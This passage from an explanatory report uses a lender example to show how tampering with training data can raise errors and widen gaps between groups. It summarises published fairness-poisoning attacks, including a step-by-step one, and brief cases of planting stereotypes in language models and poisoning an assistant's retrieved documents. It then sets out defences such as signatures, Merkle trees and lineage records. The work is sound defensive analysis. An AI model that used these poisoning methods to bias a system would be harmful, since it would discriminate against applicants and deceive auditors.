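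The lender may never learn that those refusals were mistakes, because its new repayment records cover only the applicants the model approved. If tampering makes the model refuse too many people, the default rate among approved borrowers may even fall, making the model look better than before.

Backdoors escape ordinary tests because those tests don't contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Benchmarks can also miss plain misinformation that needs no trigger, as the medical benchmarks that Alber and colleagues tried did. Even if a model makes no harmful errors in 1,000 random tests, the lender can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such errors is below about 0.3%, and only for inputs like the ones it tested.

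### What a sound measurement needs

The lender needs a protected test set whose features and labels come from somewhere other than the ordinary data path. It could pick 1,000 past loans at random, check the details against the original applications and the repayments against bank statements, and store the result where nobody with edit access to the loan table can change it. It should keep the original values rather than the prepared ones, and run them through the live preparation code before each test. The test loans are then processed the same way as real applications, so the score includes the effect of any tampering with that code. To find out about wrongly refused applicants, the lender would also have to approve a small random sample of those the model would refuse, and accept some losses.

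The lender should report errors separately for legally protected groups and for other subgroups, such as those defined by branch, type of employment or loan size. In the earlier example, 1,000 test loans would include about 20 self-employed borrowers from the affected branch. If errors among these borrowers rose from 4 in one such test set to 12 in another, the change would be about 2.8 standard errors, compared with 0.6 for the change in total errors. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. Among 50 subgroups with no real change, two or three would probably differ by more than two standard errors, so the lender should confirm a suspicious result on new cases before acting on it.

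To tell tampering from ordinary change, the lender should train a second model on a trusted version of the data, prepared with approved code, and test both models on the same protected loans. Suppose both models are wrong about 90 loans, the trusted model alone is wrong about another 10, and the live model alone is wrong about another 30. Their error rates are 10% and 12%, as before. But now only the 40 loans on which they disagree matter, and the difference is

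(30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2 standard errors

The same two-point gap is now much stronger evidence, because both models faced the same easy and difficult cases.

The trusted version should cover the same months as the live data. If it stops a year earlier, the live model may differ because the economy changed. If the lender has no clean copy of the later months, it can rebuild a sample of those loans from the original documents and train both models on that sample alone, one with the stored values and one with the rebuilt values. The lender should also train each model several times with different random seeds, since two models trained on identical data can disagree about some applicants.

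## Measuring discriminatory bias

Suppose someone relabels 300 of group B's repaid loans as defaults. Only 3% of the lender's rows change, and the overall repayment rate falls from 68% to 65%, which could look like the result of a slightly worse year. But group B's rate falls from 60% to 45%. If the model approves each group at its recorded repayment rate, the gap between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to 25. The lender will see the wider gap only if it measures each group separately.

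### Two measures of unfairness

The statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions:

SPD = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B)|

Here Ŷ = 1 means the model approves the applicant. The lender's SPD rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Some rules use a ratio instead. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) cites the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. The lender's ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.64, and 81 false labels would have been enough to push it below 0.8.

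SPD ignores which members of a group get approved. The lender could choose 60% of group A carefully and 60% of group B by drawing lots, and its SPD would be zero. The equalized odds difference (EOD) would reveal this, because it compares people with the same true outcome:

EOD = the larger, over y = 0 and y = 1, of |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B)|

Y = 1 means the applicant would repay. For y = 1, the formula compares true positive rates, the shares of reliable applicants who get approved. For y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the shares of future defaulters who get approved.

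EOD depends on true labels, a serious weakness when someone may have altered them. Suppose the lender's model made no mistakes before the tampering, and the retrained model reproduces the altered labels exactly. It rejects 300 of group B's 1,200 reliable borrowers, so the true positive rate is 75% in group B and 100% in group A, and EOD is 0.25. If the lender calculates EOD from the altered labels, those 300 people count as defaulters, so the model appears to make no mistakes and EOD is zero. SPD uses no labels, so it is 0.25 with either set of labels.

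Live loans don't solve the problem because they cover only approved applicants. The approval rate among them is 100% in both groups, so EOD is always zero. To measure bias, the lender needs the same checked labels and randomly approved applicants that it needed to measure errors.

The two measures can also conflict. The original, perfect model has an EOD of zero and an SPD of 0.10, because the groups repay at different rates. The lender could bring SPD to zero by refusing 800 reliable borrowers in group A, but that would lower group A's true positive rate to 86% and raise EOD to 0.14. A change in either number therefore needs an explanation before anyone treats it as damage.

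EOD is usually the noisier of the two. A test set of 1,000 loans has only about 80 defaulters from group B, so one wrong approval raises that group's false positive rate by more than a percentage point. Because EOD takes the larger gap and ignores its direction, chance alone pushes it above zero. The lender should record all four underlying rates along with the EOD.

### Attacking an ordinary model

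Solans and colleagues adapted the two-level optimisation used against feature selection. Their attacker takes a set of clean rows, labels everyone in the disadvantaged group "approve" and everyone in the advantaged group "refuse", and then looks for false training rows that make the retrained model disagree with those labels as much as possible:

maximise Σ_B ℓ(x, approve) + (n_B / n_A) Σ_A ℓ(x, refuse)

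ℓ is the model's loss on one person, and the ratio of group sizes stops the larger group from dominating. The attacker starts each false row from a real one with its label flipped, and then adjusts its features as in the earlier attack. Starting from a row that the model already classifies correctly usually fails, because small movements then make no difference to the score.

The attack was tested on 2,000 artificial rows and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, whose label records whether each person was rearrested within two years. The attack widened the gaps between groups in every artificial dataset, moderately affected accuracy, and did more harm where the groups already differed. An attack designed only to raise errors had much less effect on fairness.

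In the artificial data, much of the new gap came from wrongly favourable predictions for the advantaged group. The lender could therefore miss an attack like this if it checked only for reliable members of group B whom the model refused.

An attacker who knew the model and its training data got steadily better results by adding more false rows. One with only a separate sample and a substitute model did well up to about 20% false rows, but beyond that the effects became erratic and accuracy fell sharply. Rows designed against logistic regression also worked against support vector machines, which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest cases, but they had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

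### How a fairness constraint can help an attacker

Some developers train models under a fairness constraint, such as a limit on EOD. The algorithm minimises its loss only among models whose EOD on the training data is below the limit. The constraint gives small groups more influence on the model, which an attacker can exploit.

Suppose the lender's model is perfect, and someone adds 100 false loans to group B that look like loans to reliable borrowers but carry the label "defaulted". An ordinary training algorithm can keep the perfect model, which gets 100 of 10,100 training rows wrong but still makes no mistakes on real applicants. But group B had only 800 defaulters, so its recorded false positive rate is now 100/900, or 11.1%, compared with zero in group A. An algorithm that must equalise the two rates can't keep this model. It could approve 11.1% of group A's 2,400 defaulters as well,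 adding about 267 bad loans, or it could refuse the false borrowers along with real ones who resemble them.

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on COMPAS and Adult. In one version, the attacker could only choose which genuine rows to add. In the other, the attacker could also flip their labels. The attacker mainly aimed to lower accuracy, but unfairness grew too. The table gives average EODs on COMPAS test data when the number of added rows was 10% of the size of the clean training set.

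| Limit on the gap during training | No attack | Chosen genuine rows | Chosen rows, some relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The model with the strictest fairness constraint ended up the most unfair, although it had satisfied that constraint on the poisoned training data. Flipping labels added little to the effect of the sampling attack. Every row in the sampling attack was real and correctly labelled, so an auditor could not detect it by looking for false records or labels. Most of the added rows belonged to the smaller racial group and had the label that was less common in that group.

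The comparison with the unconstrained model isn't quite fair, though, because Chang and colleagues tested that model against a version of the attack that considered only accuracy. That version raised the strictest model's gap to 0.27, about the same as the unconstrained model's. The constraint still lost nearly all its benefit, but the gap reached 0.53 only under an attack designed around the constraint. The researchers also removed the records of hard-to-classify people from the clean and test data but let the attacker use them, which probably made the attack look stronger than it would be on ordinary tabular data.

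Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, found a smaller effect when they ran the same sampling attack on COMPAS with a support vector machine. The gap under the strictest constraint rose from 0.095 to 0.156. They also designed attacks that score each candidate row by how much it would add to the harm done by the rows already chosen, with a setting that shifts the attacker's aim between accuracy and fairness. A third kind of attack changes one yes/no feature in a row. The results below are for a 10% budget, a limit of 0.05 and an attacker who targets only fairness.

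| Constraint | What the attacker controls | Accuracy before and after | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Choice of rows | 94.8%, 80.2% | 0.082, 0.185 |
| Equalized odds | Labels | 94.8%, 80.5% | 0.082, 0.184 |
| Equalized odds | Features | 94.8%, 89.7% | 0.082, 0.207 |
| Demographic parity | Choice of rows | 76.8%, 75.0% | 0.095, 0.099 |
| Demographic parity | Labels | 76.8%, 76.1% | 0.095, 0.080 |
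| Demographic parity | Features | 76.8%, 79.1% | 0.095, 0.159 |

Demographic parity means an SPD of zero, so the gap in the last three rows is the SPD. In the final row, the gap grew by two-thirds while accuracy improved, so a lender judging the model by accuracy would have welcomed the change.

Stricter demographic parity made little difference to the damage from changing features, which added about 0.07 to the gap at the loosest limit Van and colleagues tested and 0.06 at the strictest. They conclude that stricter parity made the model less vulnerable because the gap under attack shrank as they tightened the limit, but the gap without an attack shrank too. Attacks with small budgets had much less effect. With 2.5% false rows and an attacker who aimed mostly to lower accuracy, accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points and the gap hardly moved.

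### The limits of protecting small groups

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a formula for the effect of group size. If an attacker replaces a random share α of the data with anything they like, the approval rate that a fixed model appears to have in a group can change by at most

α / ((1 − α)r + α)

where r is the group's share of the data. At α = 3%, this is 13.4 points for the lender's group B and 3.7 points for group A. The model itself hasn't changed, but a fair model can now look unfair on the training data, and the algorithm will reject it. The limit assumes that chance decides which rows the attacker can replace. An insider who picks 300 approved members of group B and replaces them with 300 refused ones moves the group's rate by 15 points.

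Konstantinov and Lampert found cases where even slight data corruption makes a fairness-constrained model much less accurate. Blum and colleagues later showed that randomness can reduce this loss of accuracy. Their model usually gives its normal answer, but with some probability it ignores the applicant's features and approves at a fixed rate. This lets the algorithm adjust a group's approval rate slightly instead of switching to a very different model.

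The benefit of randomness depends on the fairness constraint. Under demographic parity, the loss of accuracy is roughly proportional to α, as it is with no fairness constraint. If the model only has to equalise true positive rates, the loss can grow with √α, which is 0.1 when α is 0.01. Under equalised odds, in some cases no algorithm can avoid a large loss, even with randomness. Randomness also means that two identical applicants may get different answers, which a lender would find hard to justify to the one it refused.

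A fairness constraint can still be useful to the lender. In Chang and colleagues' tests without an attack, it cut the gap from 0.21 to about 0.07. But a lender using one should check the rows of its smallest subgroups especially carefully, starting with group B's 800 defaulters.

### A guarantee that needs unlimited false rows

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, describe an attack that doesn't require the gradients used by Solans and colleagues, so it can also target decision trees and models that compare a case with its neighbours. The attacker wants the model to approve everyone in group A and refuse everyone in group B, which would make both SPD and EOD equal to 1. The attack works as follows:

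1. Train a substitute model on the clean rows and the false rows made so far.
2. Estimate whether adding rows to group A or to group B would widen the gap more.
3. In that group, find people whose predictions go against the plan, such as members of group B whom the model approves.
4. Copy their features, label the copies to fit the plan ("repaid" for group A, "defaulted" for group B), and add them to the training data.
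5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

If step 3 finds nobody, the attacker fills in random feature values. In the experiments, the attacker built 100 candidate sets this way and kept the one with the best balance of unfairness and accuracy.

Chan and Tong support the attack with a theorem about naive Bayes, a simple model that scores each possible answer y by multiplying probabilities:

score(y) = P(y) × P(group | y) × P(feature 1 | y) × P(feature 2 | y) × …

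The model picks the answer with the higher score. If the attacker keeps adding rows whose labels match their groups, with the two labels equally common and the other features drawn at random, the first factor becomes the same for both answers and the feature factors become nearly the same. Only the group factor still differs, and its ratio between the two answers grows without limit, so the model eventually decides by group alone.

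The attack can require a very large number of false rows to change a decision. For example, an applicant in group B might have other features that make repayment five times as likely as default. Group B has 1,200 repaid loans and 800 defaults, so the applicant's odds of repayment under naive Bayes are 5 × 1,200/800, or 7.5 to 1. Adding 100 false defaults to group B lowers the odds to 6.7 to 1, and adding 300 lowers them to 5.5 to 1. If the features kept their influence, the model would refuse this applicant only after more than 5,200 false defaults. The attack also weakens the features, so the true number would be lower, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to calculate how much lower. The theorem requires both labels to be equally common, which alone would take at least 3,600 false rows, because the lender has 6,800 repaid loans and 3,200 defaults.

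Chan and Tong's experiments used German credit, a drug-use dataset and COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute. Their abstract mentions a small fraction of false rows, but their main results come from adding as many false rows as there were clean ones. With logistic regression on German credit, SPD rose by 0.78 and EOD by 0.83, while accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 18 to 42 points in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. A lender would notice both the drop in accuracy and the doubling of the dataset.

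In Chan and Tong's charts for smaller budgets, their attack generally causes more unfairness than two earlier attacks, but the loss of accuracy remains a problem for the attacker. On COMPAS with logistic regression, one of the earlier attacks raised SPD by 0.61 and lowered accuracy by 13 points, whereas Chan and Tong's raised SPD by 0.77 and lowered accuracy by 28 points. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden might prefer the earlier attack.

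Chan and Tong's models also receive group membership as an input. Without that column, an attacker has to use other features that differ between the groups.

### Language models and shared training

Tampering can bias a language model without affecting its general ability. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes planting stereotypes through training text that looks harmless. Scores on three standard benchmarks typically moved by no more than 0.1 points. However, the share of open-ended answers that another language model judged biased rose by 26 percentage points for a stereotype about religion, 50 for one about race and 62 for one about poverty.

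The lender's policy assistant is also exposed through the documents it retrieves. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) covers attacks that add plausible but biased documents to the collection an assistant searches. One of these attacks then adds the assistant's own biased answers to the collection, so later searches find those too.

Organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data also have to consider that other participants may bias the model. *Fairis* (2026) cites an attack by Kasyap and colleagues in which participants in such a project increased the disparity between groups by up to 90%. A 90% increase would widen a 10-point gap to 19 points.

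### Unequal effects of data preparation

Data preparation can widen the gap between two groups' recorded repayment rates without changing any labels. Suppose the lender's script starts to drop borrowers with less than two years of credit history, which removes 10% of group A and 40% of group B. If 75% of the 800 people dropped from group B had repaid, the group's recorded rate falls from 60% to 50%. If 60% of them had repaid, the rate stays the same, but the model has 40% fewer examples of group B to learn from.

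Even random deletion can affect groups unequally. Many teams balance their labels by randomly discarding rows with the more common label, and *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) warns that this may harm fairness. If the lender randomly kept 3,200 of its 6,800 repaid loans to match its 3,200 defaults, the recorded repayment rate would fall to about 52.3% in group A and 41.4% in group B. The gap between the groups would hardly change, at 10.9 points, but the ratio of their rates would drop from 0.86 to 0.79, just below the four-fifths line.

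Analysts can handle missing values by dropping incomplete rows or filling the gaps, and *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) argues that either can affect fairness considerably. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) reviews a previous comparison on six datasets in which filling the gaps gave higher accuracy but less fairness than dropping incomplete rows. An attacker who chooses which values are missing can make the unfairness worse, as in the earlier case where deleting some of group B's higher incomes made other members of the group look poorer.

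The order of preprocessing steps also affects bias. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) compared different orders of removing poisoned rows, cleaning, and correcting bias. Correcting bias first gave a less fair model than correcting it last, because the correction depends on what the other steps do to the data. Someone could therefore undo part of the bias correction by swapping two lines in the lender's script, without removing any step.

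The largest of these studies is by Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*. They applied common cleaning methods to five datasets about people and evaluated more than 26,000 models. Automated cleaning was more likely to make a model less fair than fairer, though it seldom made it less accurate. The details varied by type of error:

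| What the software cleaned | Effect on accuracy | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Rarely harmful | Often worse for groups defined by one attribute, but better for combinations such as race and sex |
| Outliers | Usually worse | Usually negligible, otherwise more often worse than better |
| Suspected label errors | Usually better | Better or worse, depending on the measure |

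Repairing labels tended to bring groups' true positive rates closer together, but it also tended to widen the gap in precision, which for a lender is the share of approved applicants who repay. Applicants care more about the true positive rate, while a bank cares more about precision.

Guha and colleagues found that missing values were more common in historically disadvantaged groups, but they didn't find enough evidence to say the same of outliers or label errors. They had no verified clean copy of any dataset, so they couldn't tell whether cleaning had made the records more accurate. Their label repair flipped every label that the software flagged as suspicious. If a lender used such a tool, anyone who could change its settings could relabel hundreds of loans and pass it off as quality control.

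### Stand-in features

The lender could remove the column that records group membership, but other columns may carry the same information. Suppose 80% of group B and 10% of group A live in the same district. Two-thirds of the borrowers there belong to group B, compared with about 5% elsewhere, so a borrower's district is a good stand-in for group membership.

Suppose a model approves people at the repayment rate recorded for their area, and repayment depends only on group. The recorded rate is 63.3% in the district and 69.5% elsewhere, so the groups' approval rates differ by about 4 points. If someone relabels 300 of group B's repaid loans in the district as defaults, the district's rate falls to 50.8% and the gap between the groups grows to 13 points, even though the model doesn't use the group column. The 800 members of group A who live in the district are also refused more often.

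If the model doesn't yet use district as a feature, a tamperer could introduce the 4-point gap just by adding it to the approved feature list, without changing any labels. This might also improve accuracy slightly, which would make the change easy to defend.

To look for stand-ins, the lender can train a separate model to predict group membership from the approved features. Checking columns one at a time isn't enough, because branch, contract type and loan size may together predict group membership well even if each is a weak predictor alone. If this model predicts well, the lender can retrain the loan model without each suspect column in turn and see how SPD, EOD and accuracy change. A stand-in may still be a legitimate predictor, such as income, which often differs between groups but which few lenders would ignore. The auditor has to judge whether a newly added feature improves predictions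 enough to justify the gap it creates.

### Monitoring when nobody records the group

Computing SPD or EOD requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Many organisations don't record this, and in some places the law restricts collecting it. Chan and Tong point out that their attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the group it targets.

The lender could ask a sample of applicants to state their group voluntarily, and keep the answers away from the people and software that make loan decisions. With 1,000 answers, about 200 of them from group B, the standard error of SPD would be nearly 4 points. The lender could then notice a rise in SPD from 10 points to 25, but not from 10 to 13. People who decline to answer may also differ from those who agree.

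Alternatively, the lender could guess each applicant's group from where they live. In the district example, two-thirds of the people it assigned to group B would belong to that group and the rest to group A. If the true approval rates were 70% and 45%, the lender would see about 69% and 53%, so a gap of 25 points would look like 15. It could correct for this by dividing the observed gap by 0.61, the difference in group B's share between the two areas. But the correction assumes that approval within each group doesn't depend on the area. That assumption is false if the model uses the district as a feature, so the correction fails in the case the lender most needs to detect.

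If neither method is possible, the lender can still compare approval rates by district, branch and contract type before and after each retraining. A fall from 63% to 51% in one district would deserve an investigation regardless of who lives there. This comparison can't measure discrimination against a group spread evenly across those categories.

### Attack or accident

The lender can't tell from the outcomes alone whether somebody meant to harm group B. If 300 labelling errors had fallen at random among the 6,800 repaid loans, about 53 would have been in group B. Finding all 300 there rules out chance, but not an honest mistake. The payment system at a branch that mainly serves group B might have stopped sending its records, so that every loan repaid through it looks like a default. The wrong labels would be the same as if an analyst had changed them on purpose, and so would the SPD and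 EOD.

The attacks designed by researchers also resemble accidents. Chang and colleagues compare their attack to historical discrimination and selection bias, and say this similarity would make it easy to carry out unnoticed. Adding only genuine rows from one small subgroup looks much like a badly designed sample. Solans and colleagues note that their method can model the worst effects of unintentional errors, such as consistently mislabelling photographs of people with a certain skin colour.

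The pattern of altered rows can suggest whether the changes were deliberate. Changes that cluster just around the approval threshold, or rows with odd combinations of features that all push the model the same way, are harder to explain as a broken payment feed. But a careful attacker could copy the pattern of a common fault, so the lender needs evidence from outside the model to establish intent, as it does for any other false value.

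It should correct the labels without waiting for that evidence, because the 300 borrowers repaid their loans whatever caused the error, and the AI Act's data governance duties don't depend on proving an attack.

Solans, Chang, Van, Chan and their colleagues all worked with artificial data or copies of public datasets, and none of their four papers reports a deliberate attack on the fairness of a working system. Solans and colleagues' scenarios, such as a developer who picks training data to bias a tool for predicting reoffending, are hypothetical. The four studies tested what is possible and did not investigate incidents, so they can't show whether anyone has done this outside research. Real cases could also be hard to recognise, since an organisation that finds a large gap between groups may correct it as a data error without asking whether someone caused it on purpose.

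## Recording and verifying every version of the data

If 300 of group B's repaid loans become defaults overnight, the lender can restore them quickly only if it still has the earlier rows and can prove that they are genuine. To learn who made the change, and whether anyone approved it, the lender also needs records that the person responsible couldn't rewrite. It can set this up in six steps:

1. Cut the number of accounts that can write to the data.
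2. Make a second person approve each change.
3. Save every version where nobody can overwrite it.
4. Calculate a hash of each file.
5. Sign the list of hashes.
6. Record the code, settings and inputs of every transformation.

The lender should first limit who can edit the table. If 64 accounts can change the data before it is signed, the signature will also cover any tampering by those accounts.

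### Write access and approval

In the earlier example, 60 of the 64 accounts got write access through the Branch Reporting group. If the group is made read-only, only two analysts, a database administrator and the account that runs the cleaning script keep write access. The analysts can give up theirs if they submit corrections as a file that lists each loan number, the old value, the new value and the reason. A colleague approves the file, and the script's account applies it.

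The approver should sign the file so that nobody can add lines to it unnoticed. The approver also needs a summary of the corrections by label and group, since 300 corrections may each look reasonable and still all turn group B's repaid loans into defaults. Anyone who can grant write access or edit the cleaning script shouldn't approve corrections. This separation keeps one person from tampering with the data alone, though two people can still collude.

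A small lender without enough staff to review every change could add new loan records automatically and require the second approval only for changes to labels, code, settings and existing rows.

### Saving versions

Each night, the script should write a new copy of the table instead of altering the old one. Many storage services let a customer set a retention period during which no account, not even an administrator's, can delete or overwrite a file. If each row is a kilobyte, the table is 10 megabytes and a year of nightly copies is under 4 gigabytes. The lender can easily afford to keep several years of copies, so if a false row goes unnoticed for months, a clean copy from before it was added will still exist.

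### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one label gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Because the hash depends on the file's exact bytes, sorting the same loans differently also changes it, so the lender has to fix the row order and file format before hashing.

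A hash won't reveal tampering if the person who alters the file can also replace the hash. An analyst could change a label, calculate the new hash and write it over the old one. A digital signature makes such a change detectable. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature.

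The lender should sign one list of the names and hashes of all the files in a version. If it signed the files separately, someone could combine this month's loans with last month's labels, and both signatures would still be valid. The list also needs a version number, a date and the hash of the previous list. Otherwise, someone could replace the current version with an older one that has a genuine signature.

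Nobody who can edit the data should have access to the private key or be able to change the public key or the checking program. Otherwise, an intruder could replace the public key with their own or edit the program to report success every time. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) describe a training platform that signs its own records, and acknowledge that a stolen signing key could undo the protection. They suggest replacing keys regularly and keeping them in a hardware security module, a device that signs documents without releasing the key.

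Such a device will still sign a false list if an authorised program submits one. The lender should therefore restrict which program can request signatures, and send each night's signed list to an outside auditor. A thief who later gets the key could sign new lists but couldn't change the ones the auditor already has.

### Checking one row with a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree arranges hashes so that an auditor can check one row without seeing the whole table. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) uses one to protect a labelled dataset of sound recordings. For the lender, the calculation would be

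row hash = SHA-256(loan number ‖ features ‖ label)

parent hash = SHA-256(left hash ‖ right hash)

where ‖ means joining the values end to end. With four loans, the software hashes each loan, then the first pair of hashes, then the second pair, and finally the two results. The last hash is the root, and the lender signs it. To check the third loan, an auditor needs the loan, the fourth loan's hash and the hash of the first pair. From these the auditor can recalculate the root and compare it with the signed one.

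Each extra level doubles the number of rows the tree can hold. Thirteen levels hold 8,192 rows and fourteen hold 16,384, so checking one of the lender's 10,000 rows takes 14 hashes from the tree, or 448 bytes. Checking a row in a table of 10 million would take only 24 hashes.

An outside auditor could use this to check 50 disputed loans without receiving the other 9,950. The tree also helps locate a change, whereas an ordinary hash of the whole file would only show that something had changed. The lender compares tonight's tree with last night's, starting at the root, and follows a branch that differs down 14 levels to an edited row.

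These checks prove that a row is in the table, but not that the lender included every row it should have. The signed list should therefore also give the number of loans in each group.

Keeping old versions of the data can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. If the lender deletes a borrower's row but keeps its hash, the auditor can still check the other rows. But someone who knows most of the deleted row could guess the rest and test each guess against the hash. To prevent this, the lender can add a long random number to each row before hashing it, and delete that number along with the row.

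### Lineage records

Signed versions show that the cleaned data differs from the stored data, which is expected, but they don't show whether the approved script caused the difference. To check this, the lender needs a lineage record of each transformation. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what such a record should cover for language models, including the data, code, software versions, settings and random seeds. The table adapts the idea to the lender's cleaning script.

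| Field | Example | Change it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hashes of the loan table, repayment file and exchange rates | Somebody swapped or edited an input |
| Code | Hash of the script | The script differs from the approved one |
| Settings | Valid incomes from 0 to 200,000, gaps filled with the group mean | Somebody lowered the maximum to 45,000 |
| Software | Versions of every library | A library changed without review |
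| Random seed | 4127 | The run used a different seed from the one fixed in advance |
| Output | Hash of the cleaned table | Somebody edited the table after cleaning |
| Responsibility | Who started the run, who approved the code, and when | Nobody approved the change |

The output hash of one step should match the input hash of the next. If the cleaning script recorded one hash for the cleaned table and the scaling code recorded another, the file changed between the two steps. *Poisoned Acoustics* describes a design in which each stage signs its output before the next stage reads it, and the training program stops if the root hash is wrong.

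The record should also include people's decisions about the data. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system called LIFEDATA that saves each version of the dataset together with information about the people who label the data. For the lender, this would mean recording which employee marked a loan as repaid.

Lineage records made after the fact are much weaker evidence. Some researchers use language models to infer missing lineage, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that the models may invent it. An auditor should note where lineage is missing instead of filling it in.

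### Re-running a transformation

An auditor can test a lineage record by repeating the processing it describes. On a separate machine, they check the signatures on the inputs, run the approved script with the recorded settings, and hash the result. If somebody changed 300 labels in the cleaned table after the script finished, the new hash won't match the stored table's. This works even if the tamperer used a stolen key to sign the false table. The auditor can then compare the two tables row by row to find the 300 loans whose labels were changed.

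The auditor has to take the script from the store of approved code. If someone edited the script to fill missing incomes with zero and the lender ran that version, re-running it would reproduce the false table exactly, and the hashes would match.

A run without tampering can also fail the test. If the script fills gaps with random values, two runs will differ unless they use the same seed. Even with the same seed, different versions of a library may produce different random values. The record therefore has to include the seed, the library versions and anything the script fetches while running, such as the current date or an exchange rate.

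Rounding causes smaller differences. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that splits a sum among several processors may add the parts in a different order each time. This changes the hash completely, even though the difference is too small to matter to a loan decision.

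Rounding the results before hashing removes most of these mismatches but not all, because values as close as 0.12499999 and 0.12500001 still round to 0.12 and 0.13. The auditor could instead accept small differences in each value, but an attacker can hide changes within that tolerance, as in the earlier attack on search vectors.

The lender should require the cleaning script's output to match exactly. It can store money as whole cents, keep the library versions the same and calculate column totals on one processor. These steps add little work for 10,000 rows. Training a neural network on graphics processors is harder to repeat exactly, so the lender may have to accept predictions that match within a tolerance.

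### The May 2025 guidance

The NSA, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners recommend many of these measures in their joint guidance of 22 May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

The agencies recommend signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the revised version. They want organisations to use signature methods expected to withstand quantum computers, which could break many of today's methods. Where feasible, organisations should store the data in a signed, append-only database. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of training, the organisation should stop training and audit the whole database.

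The NSA guidance recommends that buyers of outside data sign each dataset when they receive it and consider requiring the supplier to certify that it contains no known compromised data. The lender could ask its credit-data supplier for such a certificate, although it wouldn't cover problems the supplier hasn't found.

The guidance also recommends storing each altered copy of an item as a new entry, with a description of the change, but only if the copy is permanent. That leaves out augmented images that exist only during training, so the lender should hash its augmentation code too.

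### The cost of recording lineage

Several recent systems create signed lineage records automatically. AIBoMGen, the platform by Vandendriessche and colleagues, runs the training itself. Customers upload data and settings and choose an approved procedure, so they can't falsify the record by writing their own training code. The platform took about 0.4 seconds to produce each record, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. It is a prototype that supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow, so the lender would lose some flexibility by using it.

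Other systems let customers run more of their own code but rely on trusted hardware, a part of a processor that outside software can't read or alter, even if the machine's operator controls that software. The hardware signs a report containing hashes of the program it started, and the program can add hashes of its inputs and outputs. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) includes the hash of each step's record in the next step's record and stores the records in an append-only Merkle tree. In preliminary tests, this added less than 8% to training time.

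Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend this approach to large language models, whose training data may not fit in protected memory. If the data stays on an ordinary disk, somebody could alter a record after the program has hashed the dataset but before training reads it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, so the system combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

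dataset hash = h(record 1 ‖ 1) × h(record 2 ‖ 2) × …

The multiplication keeps its result within a fixed range of numbers. Including each record's position reveals whether somebody has swapped two records on the disk. But the hash can't reveal the batch-ordering attack described earlier, because it is designed to ignore the order in which training reads the data.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, which records how training used each case. The table compares running times with and without three of these systems.

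| System and task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen, 100 passes of training | 230.8 s | 231.2 s |
| PAL\*M, preparing text held in memory | 236.7 s | 237.7 s |
| PAL\*M, preparing text read from disk | 236.1 s | 378.6 s |
| FG-Trac, one training pass, small photographs | 9.31 s | 9.47 s |
| FG-Trac, one training pass, brain scans of 871 people | 0.53 s | 1.31 s |
| FG-Trac, one training pass, brain scans of 582 people | 0.28 s | 0.83 s |

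When data was read from disk, text preparation took 60% longer with PAL\*M than without it. Chantasantitam and colleagues report this as 37.6% because they divide the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M. The times without PAL\*M already include the slowdown from running on trusted hardware, so a lender moving from ordinary machines would see a larger increase.

Some of FG-Trac's overhead comes from estimating how much each case influenced the model's predictions, a step the lender could do without. Its logs reached about 1.2 gigabytes for 60,000 small photographs, roughly 120 times the size of one nightly copy of the lender's table.

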